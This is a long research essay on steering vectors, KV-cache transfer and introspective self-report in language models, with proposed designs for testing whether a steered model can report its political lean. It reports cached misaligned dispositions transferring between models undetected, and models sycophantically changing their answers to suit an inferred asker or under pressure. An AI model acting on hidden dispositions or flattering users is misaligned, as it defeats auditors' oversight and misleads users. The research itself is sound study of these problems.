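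The cache can carry a general disposition as well as a concept. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned small models to behave in a new way, then had the original models write answers using the fine-tuned models' caches. The original models began answering in German, for example. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original never did on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. Skills, such as converting sentences into a formal structure, mostly did not transfer. A political lean is more like a disposition than a skill, so a vector applied only to earlier tokens might well shift the policy answers a model writes afterward.

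### A concept behind a placeholder

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested whether a model could report such a trace, using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight programming model. The first message told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it. The researchers wrote the model's reply, "{ }", themselves. They added a concept vector to layers 21–42 of 64 while the model processed these two messages, then switched it off and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

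The text was identical with and without an injection, and "{ }" contains no clue to the concept. At first, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how later tokens can draw on stored activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without an injection, the document raised the probability by only 0.6 percentage points, so it had not simply made the model more agreeable.

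The same document had a very different effect on another large model. The table gives the average of the accuracy on injected and uninjected trials, where 50% is chance:

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama reported an injection in 97% of trials that had none. The wording of the question mattered just as much. When the researchers asked the 32-billion-parameter model whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" to it, accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with a page of meaningless Latin. A model could answer that question from the effect of the concept, without detecting any interference.

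A general push toward "yes" could explain part of the rise. Injections changed the answers to obvious factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but this control has the same weakness as Lindsey's, described earlier, because a firm "no" barely moves even under a strong push. Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better control. Injections raised "yes" on these by up to 25.8 points, depending on the document. With several documents, this rise was larger than the rise on the question about injection, but with the explanatory document it was smaller. Random noise of the same size as the vectors raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concepts, so the effect depends on what the vector represents.

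### Measuring identification in bits

The researchers also asked the model which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, including love, death, bread and programming, and it had to answer with a number. The order of the list changed between trials.

The researchers measured the result in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model's choices carried 0.61 bits without the explanatory document and 1.05 bits with it, which is roughly like narrowing nine candidates to six, and then to a little over four. These figures come from layer 62, whose activations the researchers converted into next-token probabilities. Some of the information was lost in the last two layers, so the model's actual answers would have contained less.

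Bits measure how closely the choices follow the injections, which is not the same as being right:

I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers inject concept i and the model chooses concept j. If a model called itself liberal after every conservative injection and conservative after every liberal one, it would score one full bit, the maximum for two options, while being wrong every time. A political experiment should therefore report accuracy too.

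With the document, the average probability of the correct concept was about 30%, compared with 11% by chance, but it varied widely by concept. It was 99.7% for programming and 95.6% for truth, but below 1% for cats and bread. The programming and truth results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the model chose programming 43% of the time and truth 32% across all nine injections. The result for love is better evidence, because the model chose it 38.9% of the time after a "love" injection and 4.8% of the time overall.

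With the highest-scoring prompt, which reached 1.66 bits, the model could not tell better than chance whether there had been an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found the reverse, that models detect an injection without knowing its content, so apparently either ability can occur without the other.

In a preliminary test of a disposition, the researchers built a vector from the difference between the model and a version fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. Injecting it raised "yes" by an average of 2.0 points on the question about injection and by 16.6 points on questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Using the fine-tuned model's own cache instead raised it by 0.8 and 11.9 points, respectively. The researchers do not count either result as detection. Together with Loos and Eberle's study, which used different models and measures, this work raises the possibility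 that a cached disposition could change what a model does without the model being able to report it.

### Keeping or clearing the cache

Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a similar design in June 2026 with 40 vectors and two models, Qwen3 8B and 32B. The vectors represented emotions, mental states, the effects of real and fictional drugs, and a few traits such as honesty. In a scripted conversation, the model called a tool that applied an unnamed vector, and "{ }" again replaced anything the model might have written. After the steering ended, the model had to identify the vector from ten lettered options, each with a name and description. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct letter.

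The researchers then asked the same question after clearing the steering from the earlier tokens. The text stayed the same, so any difference between the two scores must come from the altered cache. With the cleared cache, both models scored close to the chance level of 10%. Keeping the steered cache raised the smaller model's score by 8.2 points, to about 18%, and the larger model's by 14.3, to about 24%. A short essay arguing that models can introspect, taken from *Latent Introspection*, had added 4.5 points to the larger model's gain and 1.6 to the smaller's.

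The gains varied widely between vectors. In the larger model, the groups for emotions, mental states and familiar drugs each gained 16 to 20 points on average, while several invented drugs gained almost nothing. The group closest to a political lean, which contained honesty and sycophancy, gained only about 5 points. But it had just four vectors, and the other two were for the Golden Gate Bridge and goblins.

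These figures are rough. The team ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon and relied heavily on AI-written code. It also chose the steering strength at which the models best identified each vector, which may have inflated the gains. When the models could write freely under steering, keeping the cache made almost no difference to how well they described the vector.

Ferrara tested whether keeping the steered cache helps models of 7 and 8 billion parameters correctly report steered pain, sadness and fear, and found almost no gain. The models wrote answers to ordinary tasks under steering, then reported their state with the steered cache and again after reprocessing the same text without steering. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose, usually with 120 trials each, the steered cache never led to a correct report that the text alone had missed.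 In the other two, it did so once.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Ferrara's models could answer that nothing had changed, and he counted the answer they chose. Black and Bloom did not offer that option and counted small rises in probability. When Ferrara also looked at probabilities, he found traces of joy, calm and topics such as music, mostly in Qwen2.5 7B, but none of pain or sadness. Black and Bloom's smaller model gained about 14 points on pleasant states and 5 on unpleasant ones. Such traces may be real, but an auditor who sees only the model's chosen answer could easily miss them.

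### Introspection or ordinary reading?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call their result introspection in a narrow sense, because the model's report depends on an internal state and nobody could have made that report from the transcript alone. This definition leaves open how the model uses the information.

If the first message had contained the word "love", the model could have picked "love" from a list because later tokens attended to that word, and nobody would call that introspection. In the same way, an injection might make the placeholder resemble a token about love, which the model then processes like any other part of its context. *Latent Introspection* accepts this as a possible explanation and does not claim that the model represents its own state as a state. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the effects of steering can persist in the cache without the model recognising them.

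Zou and colleagues traced part of the reading process. When they injected a concept into one of ten tokens, the final token attended more to the token just after the altered one. When they redirected the attention heads that select the position, the models most often output the new position instead. Models also use attention this way to read ordinary text, so finding this mechanism alone cannot settle the dispute. In their other control, printing the concept word in the list rarely led to reports of an injection there, which is some evidence against ordinary reading.

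The model in *Latent Introspection* also did not seem to identify how it had been altered. It reported the intervention about as accurately when the prompt falsely described it as fine-tuning as when the prompt correctly described it as an injection. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that models respond to irregularities in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that unusual text also alters a model's activations, so a model could have access to the change and still misidentify its source.

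Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, offer the clearest evidence that a cached state can be about something other than the model itself. Their models wrote, without steering, about visits to two places with meaningless names like "Zone K7". The researchers then reprocessed the same text, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only to the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would choose. In five of seven models, the pleasant vector made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and the unpleasant vector made it less likely, with larger doses having larger effects. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect, so the vector had not just made one name more likely. The effect also appeared when the replies about the zones were empty.

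Berg and Kaiser then changed the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya. Steering Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in the three models they tested. It also shifted the model's predictions about a third person who had visited neither zone. When the model and Maya visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's visits had somewhat more effect, but the state seems to have attached mainly to the place.

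A political version could start with a neutral message and the reply "{ }", and apply a conservative, liberal or random vector to those tokens only. The experimenter would then turn the steering off and ask the model which of five positions, from very liberal to very conservative, is closest to its own. The experimenter would measure the probabilities of the five answer letters, whose order would change between trials, then clear the cache and repeat the question to get a baseline. The experimenter would also ask policy questions from the same cached starting point. If those answers haven't changed, the model has no altered lean to describe. Finally, the experimenter would ask which position the user holds. If a conservative vector shifts that answer as much as the model's answer about itself, the model has probably picked up a conservative tone from its context, much as it picked up the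 appeal of a zone from Maya's visits.

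## Inferring one's politics from one's own words

With the placeholder "{ }", the model had none of its own writing to read. In an ordinary conversation, a steered model has usually written something before anyone asks about its politics, and that text alone could explain its answer.

Output inference can explain many patterns in a steered model's self-description. Suppose rightward steering makes a model argue against a higher minimum wage, and the model then calls itself conservative. If it inferred this from its own argument, the label should flip when the experimenter reverses the vector and appear more often at higher doses. The label should usually match the model's measured lean, and it should stay the same when the experimenter rewords the question or replaces the labels with letters. The controls for direct pull would all find nothing, because the vector would have no direct effect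 on the label. The model would not need an unusual ability to make this inference, since GPT-4o rated the slant of Kim and colleagues' essays much as human readers did.

### How people read their own behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people do something similar. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, an article on why people start to act like their avatars in virtual worlds, describes the two propositions of his self-perception theory. People learn their own attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. When internal cues are weak or ambiguous, a person "is functionally in the same position as an outside observer". The theory therefore gives behaviour more weight when people have less access to their inner states. A language model seems a good candidate for this kind of self-inference, since it has a complete record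 of what it has written and, judging by the injection experiments, often has little ability to report its internal state.

The best-known political evidence comes from the 2010 Swedish election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to mark their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and then to rate 12 policy statements on the same kind of scale. For 113 volunteers, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the opposite side and stuck it over the original. The other 47 kept their real answers.

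On average, the experimenter changed 6.8 answers by about 36 millimetres each. When asked to justify some of the changed answers, participants corrected only 22% of them, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. The experimenter then added up the answers. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, compared with 1.7 millimetres in the control group.

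This failure to notice a swapped answer is called choice blindness. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants were open to changing sides, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided before and after. Only 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. About half of the people whose vote did not change cited their ideology or how they had voted before, so they had evidence about themselves that was not on the sheet.

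The effect on voting may not be general. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in swapped answers than in real ones, even when they had not noticed the swap. This may be because some trace of the original attitude survived, or because people miss more swaps on questions where they were already unsure. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of similar false feedback in the United States, favours an explanation close to Bem's, in which participants treat their survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons for them.

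### Do models trust their own transcript?

A model can acquire a preference just by stating one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The model held no hidden choice, because every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. Once the model had made a choice, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of runs, and its explanations were consistent with it too. Similarly, a model with no settled view on the minimum wage could give a conservative answer by chance and then describe itself as conservative.

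Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness more directly. Fifteen models each chose the better of two chatbot replies, and Wu then told them, without any pressure, that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Wu left the record of the choice intact, whereas Hall and colleagues had changed it, but in both studies the models usually relied on the written record.

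When Wu limited the model's first answer to a choice without reasoning, four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. These models had apparently relied on their written reasoning to spot the mistake, rather than remembering that they had preferred the other reply. Six models did almost perfectly either way, but they could still read the choice they had made. Models can also agree merely to comply. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to abandon it, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

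A model's response to earlier text also depends on whose text it appears to be. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when the researchers showed it that answer. This tendency largely disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model of similar size.

Models don't always accept inserted text as their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected trivial preferences that a model stated consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, and then inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for the opposite. They inserted this text, which they call a prefill, into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

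When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of these prefills as not its own, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. It often went back to its usual preference without recognising the prefill. It did this 28% of the time when the prefill was a complete earlier reply, the method closest to a political test. Style mismatches mainly affected whether models recognised the text as foreign, and preference mismatches mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer. The transcript therefore isn't the only influence on what a model says it prefers. Wang and colleagues left out politics because a model might reject a political statement just by considering what its assistant character would say, a problem that a political experiment has to deal with.

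### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey tested whether models check a prefill against their earlier activations. He gave the model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test with a vector added only while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted word. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with doses from 1 to 16, and compared several conditions:

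- With no vector, the model usually disowned the word.
- With a vector for the inserted word, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned it significantly less often, but only when the injection was in a certain range of layers.
- With a vector for a different word, the model did not become similarly willing to accept the inserted one, so the effect depended on the match.
- With the matching vector added during the later question instead, there was no similar effect.

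Sometimes the model also invented a reason why "bread" had come to mind. The drop in disowned words was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other models. Lindsey compared the models at whichever layer and dose gave each its largest drop, which probably makes the drops look somewhat bigger than they would at settings chosen in advance.

The visible text was the same in every condition, so a model that relied only on this text would have answered the same way each time. Something the model stored from the sentence must have affected its answer. Lindsey interprets this to mean that the model compares the inserted word with what it had been about to say, which would be a form of introspection on an earlier intention.

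A simpler reading is that the vector made the sentence itself seem to be about bread. The model could then have judged "bread" a reasonable response to it, as it might when judging someone else's answer. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly, to make sure the vector had not overwritten its perception of the text. But a model could copy every word and still associate the sentence with bread. One could separate the two explanations by telling the model that another assistant gave the answer and asking whether that assistant meant it. If the vector made "intended" equally likely there, the model need not have consulted its own intention in the original test.

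The most effective layer here was just over halfway through Opus 4.1. The best layer for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through, did not work. Recognising an inserted word and reporting an injected thought therefore probably use different mechanisms, so showing that a model can do one of them in politics would not establish that it can do the other.

### What another reader could guess

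An experimenter can measure how much a self-description adds to the transcript with an observer baseline, in which another model reads the transcript and guesses the steered model's lean. If the observer does as well as the steered model, the self-description gives a reader no new information, although the steered model might still have reached its answer without relying on the transcript.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of comparing a model with an outsider. They define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from one's training data. To test for it, they trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether a number it gave would be even or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's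 behaviour. If both had learned only from the examples, the first should have had no advantage in predicting its own answers.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by working out its answer internally and then identifying the feature it was asked about. Models needed training to do this. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour from 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer, to 49.4%. Models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories.

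An outside model might do worse just because it is a different kind of model. Lindsey reports that Song, Hu and Mahowald found models better at predicting models similar to themselves, but no better at predicting themselves than that similarity would explain. On this view, Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. Lindsey prefers to call what Binder and colleagues measured "self-modelling", and keeps "introspection" for access to current internal states.

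In a steering experiment, the best answer to this objection is to use an unsteered copy of the same model as the observer. The copy has identical weights, so any advantage the steered model has over it can't be explained by greater similarity or better knowledge of the model's habits. If the copy reads the transcript as its own conversation, it is also equivalent to the steered model with the vector turned off and its effects cleared from the cache.

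The stricter definition from Song, Lederman and colleagues requires the steered model to beat every outside method that uses no more computation, not just one observer. An experimenter should therefore also try simpler methods, such as a classifier trained on labelled transcripts. A much larger model uses more computation, so its win would not count against introspection under this definition. An auditor would still want to know if it won, because then there would be no need to ask the steered model.

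Suppose the observer identifies the lean correctly in 150 of 200 transcripts, and the steered model in 156. The experimenter should look at the transcripts on which they differ. If the steered model is right on 12 that the observer gets wrong, and wrong on 6 that the observer gets right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 24% of the time, so the six extra correct answers would be weak evidence that the steered model does better. The strength of the steering also matters. If it makes the model cite the Cato Institute against the minimum wage, almost any reader will guess its lean, and the steered model has little room to do better.

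Beating the observer still doesn't establish introspective tracking, because direct pull can also make a self-description more accurate than the transcript alone would allow.

### Crossing the vector with the text

A more direct approach is to make the text and the vector disagree. Lederman and Mahowald came close to this when they inserted the injected word as the model's first reply. The inserted word alone never led either model to report an injection. But the word always matched the vector, so the experiment could not show which one a model would follow if the two conflicted.

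A political version could begin with a question about raising the minimum wage to $15. The experimenter applies a left or right vector while the model processes the question, then turns it off. The model's reply is a statement that the experimenter has inserted, either that the rise would lift many workers out of poverty or that it would cost many workers their jobs. The experimenter then asks whether the model is liberal or conservative, using letters for the two options and swapping them between trials. In this table, the last column contains invented results:

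| Vector | Inserted statement | Label if the model reads only its text | Label if the model reads only its state | Chooses "conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Liberal | Liberal | 10% |
| Left | Right | Conservative | Liberal | 70% |
| Right | Left | Liberal | Conservative | 25% |
| Right | Right | Conservative | Conservative | 85% |

When the steering vector and the statement agree, both explanations predict the same label. Only the two rows where they conflict can show whether the model infers its politics from its text or from its internal state. In those rows of the invented results, the model's label usually matches the statement.

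All four rows are useful for measuring how much each influence matters. If p(V, T) is the rate of "conservative" answers with vector V and text T, then:

text effect = ½[p(L, R) − p(L, L) + p(R, R) − p(R, L)]

vector effect = ½[p(R, L) − p(L, L) + p(R, R) − p(L, R)]

Here the text effect is 60 percentage points and the vector effect is 15. The model's label depends mainly on its own words, but also on something that is not in them.

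This design also sets the observer baseline at 50%. Each statement appears equally often with each vector, so someone reading the transcript can't expect to guess the vector better than chance. In the example, the model's label matches the vector 57.5% of the time and the statement 80% of the time. With enough trials to rule out chance, the 7.5 points above the baseline could only have come from the activations.

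The 15-point shift in the model's label could have come from the activations in several ways. The vector might have changed how the model read the statement, so that a left-wing argument seemed more moderate after rightward steering. The experimenter can check this by attributing the same statement to a stranger and asking the model about the stranger's politics. If the vector shifts that answer by 15 points too, the effect isn't specific to how the model describes itself. The cached values could also favour one label directly, although using letters for the labels makes this less likely.

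The text effect needs a similar check, because a right-wing statement might make "conservative" more likely regardless of who said it. Following *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, the experimenter could attribute the statement to another assistant and again ask the model about its own politics. If the effect fell from 60 points to 10, most of it would depend on the model treating the words as its own, as self-perception theory predicts. If it stayed near 60, the statement would be affecting the answer mostly regardless of its source.

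The inserted statements should resemble the model's usual writing, since the model is more likely to recognise them as foreign if the style differs. The experimenter could have the unsteered model write left-wing and right-wing statements, then choose a pair that readers place equally far from the centre. It would also help to ask the model, in some trials, whether it meant the statement. If it disowns the right-wing statement in 60% of trials after leftward steering and 35% after rightward steering, its assistant character alone cannot explain the difference, because the model and the statement are the same in both conditions. That would be a political counterpart to Lindsey's result and would need the same check with another assistant's answer.

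A model that infers its politics from its text may still describe itself correctly. Hall and colleagues' false answers changed how some people intended to vote, and an inserted argument could likewise change a model's later answers on policy. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the political lean in all four conditions, by starting from the same point in the conversation and asking policy questions instead of asking the model about its politics. If the model calls itself conservative after a left vector and a right-wing statement, and its policy answers are also conservative, the label is accurate even though it contradicts the vector. If its policy answers still lean left, the model has based that label on a sentence it did not write rather than on the tendency that still governs its answers.

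## What a model's rating of its own politics measures

To get more detail than a label gives, an experimenter can ask a steered model to rate its politics, say from 0 (very liberal) to 9 (very conservative), and check whether the rating rises and falls with the strength of the steering. Nobody seems to have validated such a rating, but research on models' ratings of their own moods suggests that steering could move it even if it is a poor measure of the model's lean. The lean is also hard to determine, because it changes with who is asking and the kind of question.

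### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rate its own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity during ordinary conversations. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe readings of the model's activations taken before each question. These results were encouraging, but *Don't Ask*, a larger follow-up by Martorell and Bianchi, was far less favourable.

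The follow-up covered eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on subjects such as meal planning and burnout. After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added a question to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The original conversation continued without the question, so the question could not affect later turns.

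Models tend to give the same one or two digits over and over. The researchers therefore used the average digit, weighted by the probability p(i) that the model gives to each digit i:

r = Σ i · p(i)

A model that gives 5 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30% has a rating of 5.3, although its most likely answer is 5.

The probe for each mood came from replies that the model had written under instructions to be, for example, happy or sad. Martorell and Bianchi read it at three points: during the reply before the question, at the start of the answer to the question, and at the start of the next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked the question. With eight models and four moods, they had 32 model–mood pairs to examine. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings the probe explained:

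| Where the probe was read | Pairs with a clear positive association | Variation explained in those pairs | Variation explained in all 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply before the question | 13 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Start of the answer | 19 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| Start of the next reply, without the question | 4 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

A figure of 13.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, and 2.0% to about 0.14. Even the higher figure may make the ratings look more accurate than they are. The probe reading behind it comes from the same token that produces the digit, so the probe may partly be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

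These figures exclude the general trend from turn to turn, because two quantities that both drift over a conversation can correlate even if neither depends on the other. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the probe's reading of wellbeing fell by 0.63 standard deviations, so someone who tracked only the ratings would have been misled into thinking that the models were getting happier.

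### What the question does to the state

Asking the model for a rating moved the typical probe reading by about 3 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation without the question. Asking how long the last reply had been moved the readings almost as far and, on average, in the same direction, so the shift has little to do with asking about feelings. It may come from the format, since every question required a single-digit answer and the probes were trained on full replies.

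The question also removed most of the differences between conversations. In the typical pair, the readings varied only a fifth as much after the question as without it. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply raised the association with the earlier state by only 0.05 at most, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

Steering along a mood's own probe direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs and the wrong way in two. The steering stayed on throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. Going from a negative dose to a positive dose of the same size raised the average wellbeing rating by 2.1 points and the other three averages by 0.9 to 1.0.

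The timing of the steering matters for interpreting this result. When the researchers steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model during the conversation but stopped before the question, its ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity moved by no more than 0.04 points, even though the steering had pushed the probe readings of the preceding reply 9 to 16 standard deviations from normal. Only the focus rating moved noticeably, by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 when the steering stayed on throughout. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68–104% of the full effect.

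The rating therefore depended mostly on the vector's effect while the model read and answered the question. The model could still have used the stored activations from earlier tokens, but it apparently didn't for three of the four moods. The test covered only one small model, and larger models have sometimes identified vectors from those stored activations alone. Even so, a political rating that changes under continuous steering may be very weak evidence of the state that shaped the model's earlier policy answers.

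Random vectors can move a rating too. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering along a mood's own probe moved the rating more than any of 20 random vectors of the same length for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for wellbeing. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe had the largest effect only for wellbeing. For each of the other three moods, at least 11 random vectors moved the rating more than the probe did, in one case by almost 4 points.

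### Which state, and whose?

A useful rating of happiness should follow happiness more closely than it follows focus. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with the readings of all four probes at the start of the answer. The matching probe had the strongest association in only 9 of 32 cases, and matching probes to moods at random would give about 8. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the focus rating's association was 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

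The ratings also tended to rise and fall together, although the moods measured by the probes before the question did not. A model may generally tend to give high or low numbers, which would affect its answers to all four questions. Similarity between the probes explained only a small part of the mismatch.

The researchers also asked each model to rate how happy "the assistant" and the user seemed. If the ratings were specific to the model, its self-rating should have matched its rating of the assistant much more closely than its rating of the user. Its self-rating had an association of 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of the assistant, depending on the mood, and 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user.

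Larger models were better at separating themselves from the user, and their ratings of different moods were less alike. But their ratings did not match the right probe, or the state before the question, any better. The study used one wording per mood and compressed versions of the models, so a different question or a much larger model might give better results.

Given these results, a change in the model's rating under steering is weak evidence of political self-knowledge. The rating could move because the vector affects only the answer, shifts any rating the model gives, or changes how the model represents the whole conversation. An experimenter could test for more specific effects by using separate vectors for economic and social views. If the ratings reflect self-knowledge, the economic vector should move the model's rating of its economic views more than its rating of its social views,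 and the social vector should do the reverse. Both should move the model's rating of itself more than its rating of the user.

### When steering moves the yardstick

People who call themselves moderate are comparing their views with what they take to be the political centre. If steering shifts where a model places the centre along with its policy answers, its rating of itself could stay the same.

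The best evidence for this comes from *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang used Kim and colleagues' method to find a left–right direction in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then steered 8 to 96 attention heads at strengths from −30 to 30. The steered models classified 240 one-sentence policy statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress.

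When Zhang steered 32 heads of Llama 2 at the strongest leftward dose, the model labelled most of the statements conservative. At the strongest rightward dose, it labelled the great majority of the same statements liberal. Steering can't simply have made the matching label more likely, because rightward steering would then have produced more "conservative" labels. A later thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), attributes the pattern to the model rating statements relative to its own position, so that the centre appears to move right when the model moves left.

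Zhang measured the correlation between dose and average label for five choices of how many heads to steer. In Llama 2, all five had the sign that fits a moving centre, with sizes from 0.72 to 0.99. Four of Qwen's five did as well, from 0.67 to 0.99. Llama 3.1 went the other way in four of five, from 0.43 to 0.94, so leftward steering made it call more statements liberal. Each correlation rests on only seven averages, one per dose, so those below about 0.75 could easily be due to chance. A high correlation also shows that the labels changed steadily, but not that they changed much. (Zhang's published coding of the labels would reverse all the signs. For Llama 2, the paper's diagram of the label changes confirms the direction given here, but for the other two models it rests on the paper's own description.)

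Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 treats its own ideology and the slant of a text as the same dimension. Direct pull would produce the same results, because a vector that makes the word "conservative" more likely could make the model apply that label to anything it rates. If Llama 3.1 called itself conservative under rightward steering, the experimenter would need to check whether it also called everyone else conservative before interpreting the answer.

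Zhang also prompted Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral. Under strong leftward steering, its rewrite of a statement about transgender rights included the phrase "systemic oppression and discrimination". GPT-5 judged that the rewrites as a whole moved left under leftward steering and right under rightward steering, though rightward steering also made the text less coherent. These shifts could mean that steering changed what the model treats as neutral, or that the vector puts partisan phrases into any text the model writes.

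The same directions had much less effect on simulated votes. Zhang asked the models whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative. The liberal almost always chose Biden, regardless of steering. For the conservative, rightward steering made Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often but made Llama 2 choose Biden more often, while Qwen changed little. Zhang takes the results as a sign that voting depends on more than the left–right direction. A simpler explanation for the liberal voter is that the question was about someone else's vote, and a model that had become more conservative should still expect a liberal to choose Biden.

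The moving yardstick is easier to see with numbers. Suppose policy positions run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and the model rates itself by comparing its position p with the point c that it takes to be the centre:

self-rating = p − c

Before steering, a model whose policy answers sit at −2 and which places the centre at 0 rates itself −2. In the table, steering moves its policy answers to −6, and where it places the centre may or may not move with them. The last column shows how it would rate someone else's statement that is really at 0.

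| Condition | Policy position | Perceived centre | Rating of itself | Rating of the central statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Steered left, centre stays put | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Steered left, centre moves halfway | −6 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Steered left, centre moves all the way | −6 | −4 | −2 | 4 |

In the bottom row, the model has moved a long way to the left, but its self-rating is unchanged. An experimenter who saw only the self-rating would conclude that the model had failed to detect its new lean.

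The central statement provides a way to correct for this. If its true position is a, the model rates it a − c, so subtracting that from the self-rating gives

(p − c) − (a − c) = p − a

The subtraction cancels the perceived centre, and the difference is −6 in all three steered rows. It also helps with the opposite pattern in Llama 3.1, because if the vector adds the same amount to every rating, including the model's rating of itself, that amount cancels too.

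The correction works only if steering shifts all the ratings equally, but Zhang found that rightward steering changed the models' judgements of statements more than leftward steering did. The experimenter should use several reference statements, from clearly left-wing to clearly right-wing, and check whether their ratings shift by the same amount. The model must rate these statements under the same steering as it rates itself. Ratings near either end of a 0-to-9 scale need extra care because they have little room to move further in that direction.

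### Who is asking

Without steering, a model's political answers can change sharply depending on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel measured this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30,990 answers to the Political Compass Test and to questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. For many of the Pew questions, they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so they could check which party's voters each model resembled.

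On the 500 most partisan of these questions, they added a single sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The wording of the question itself stayed the same:

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

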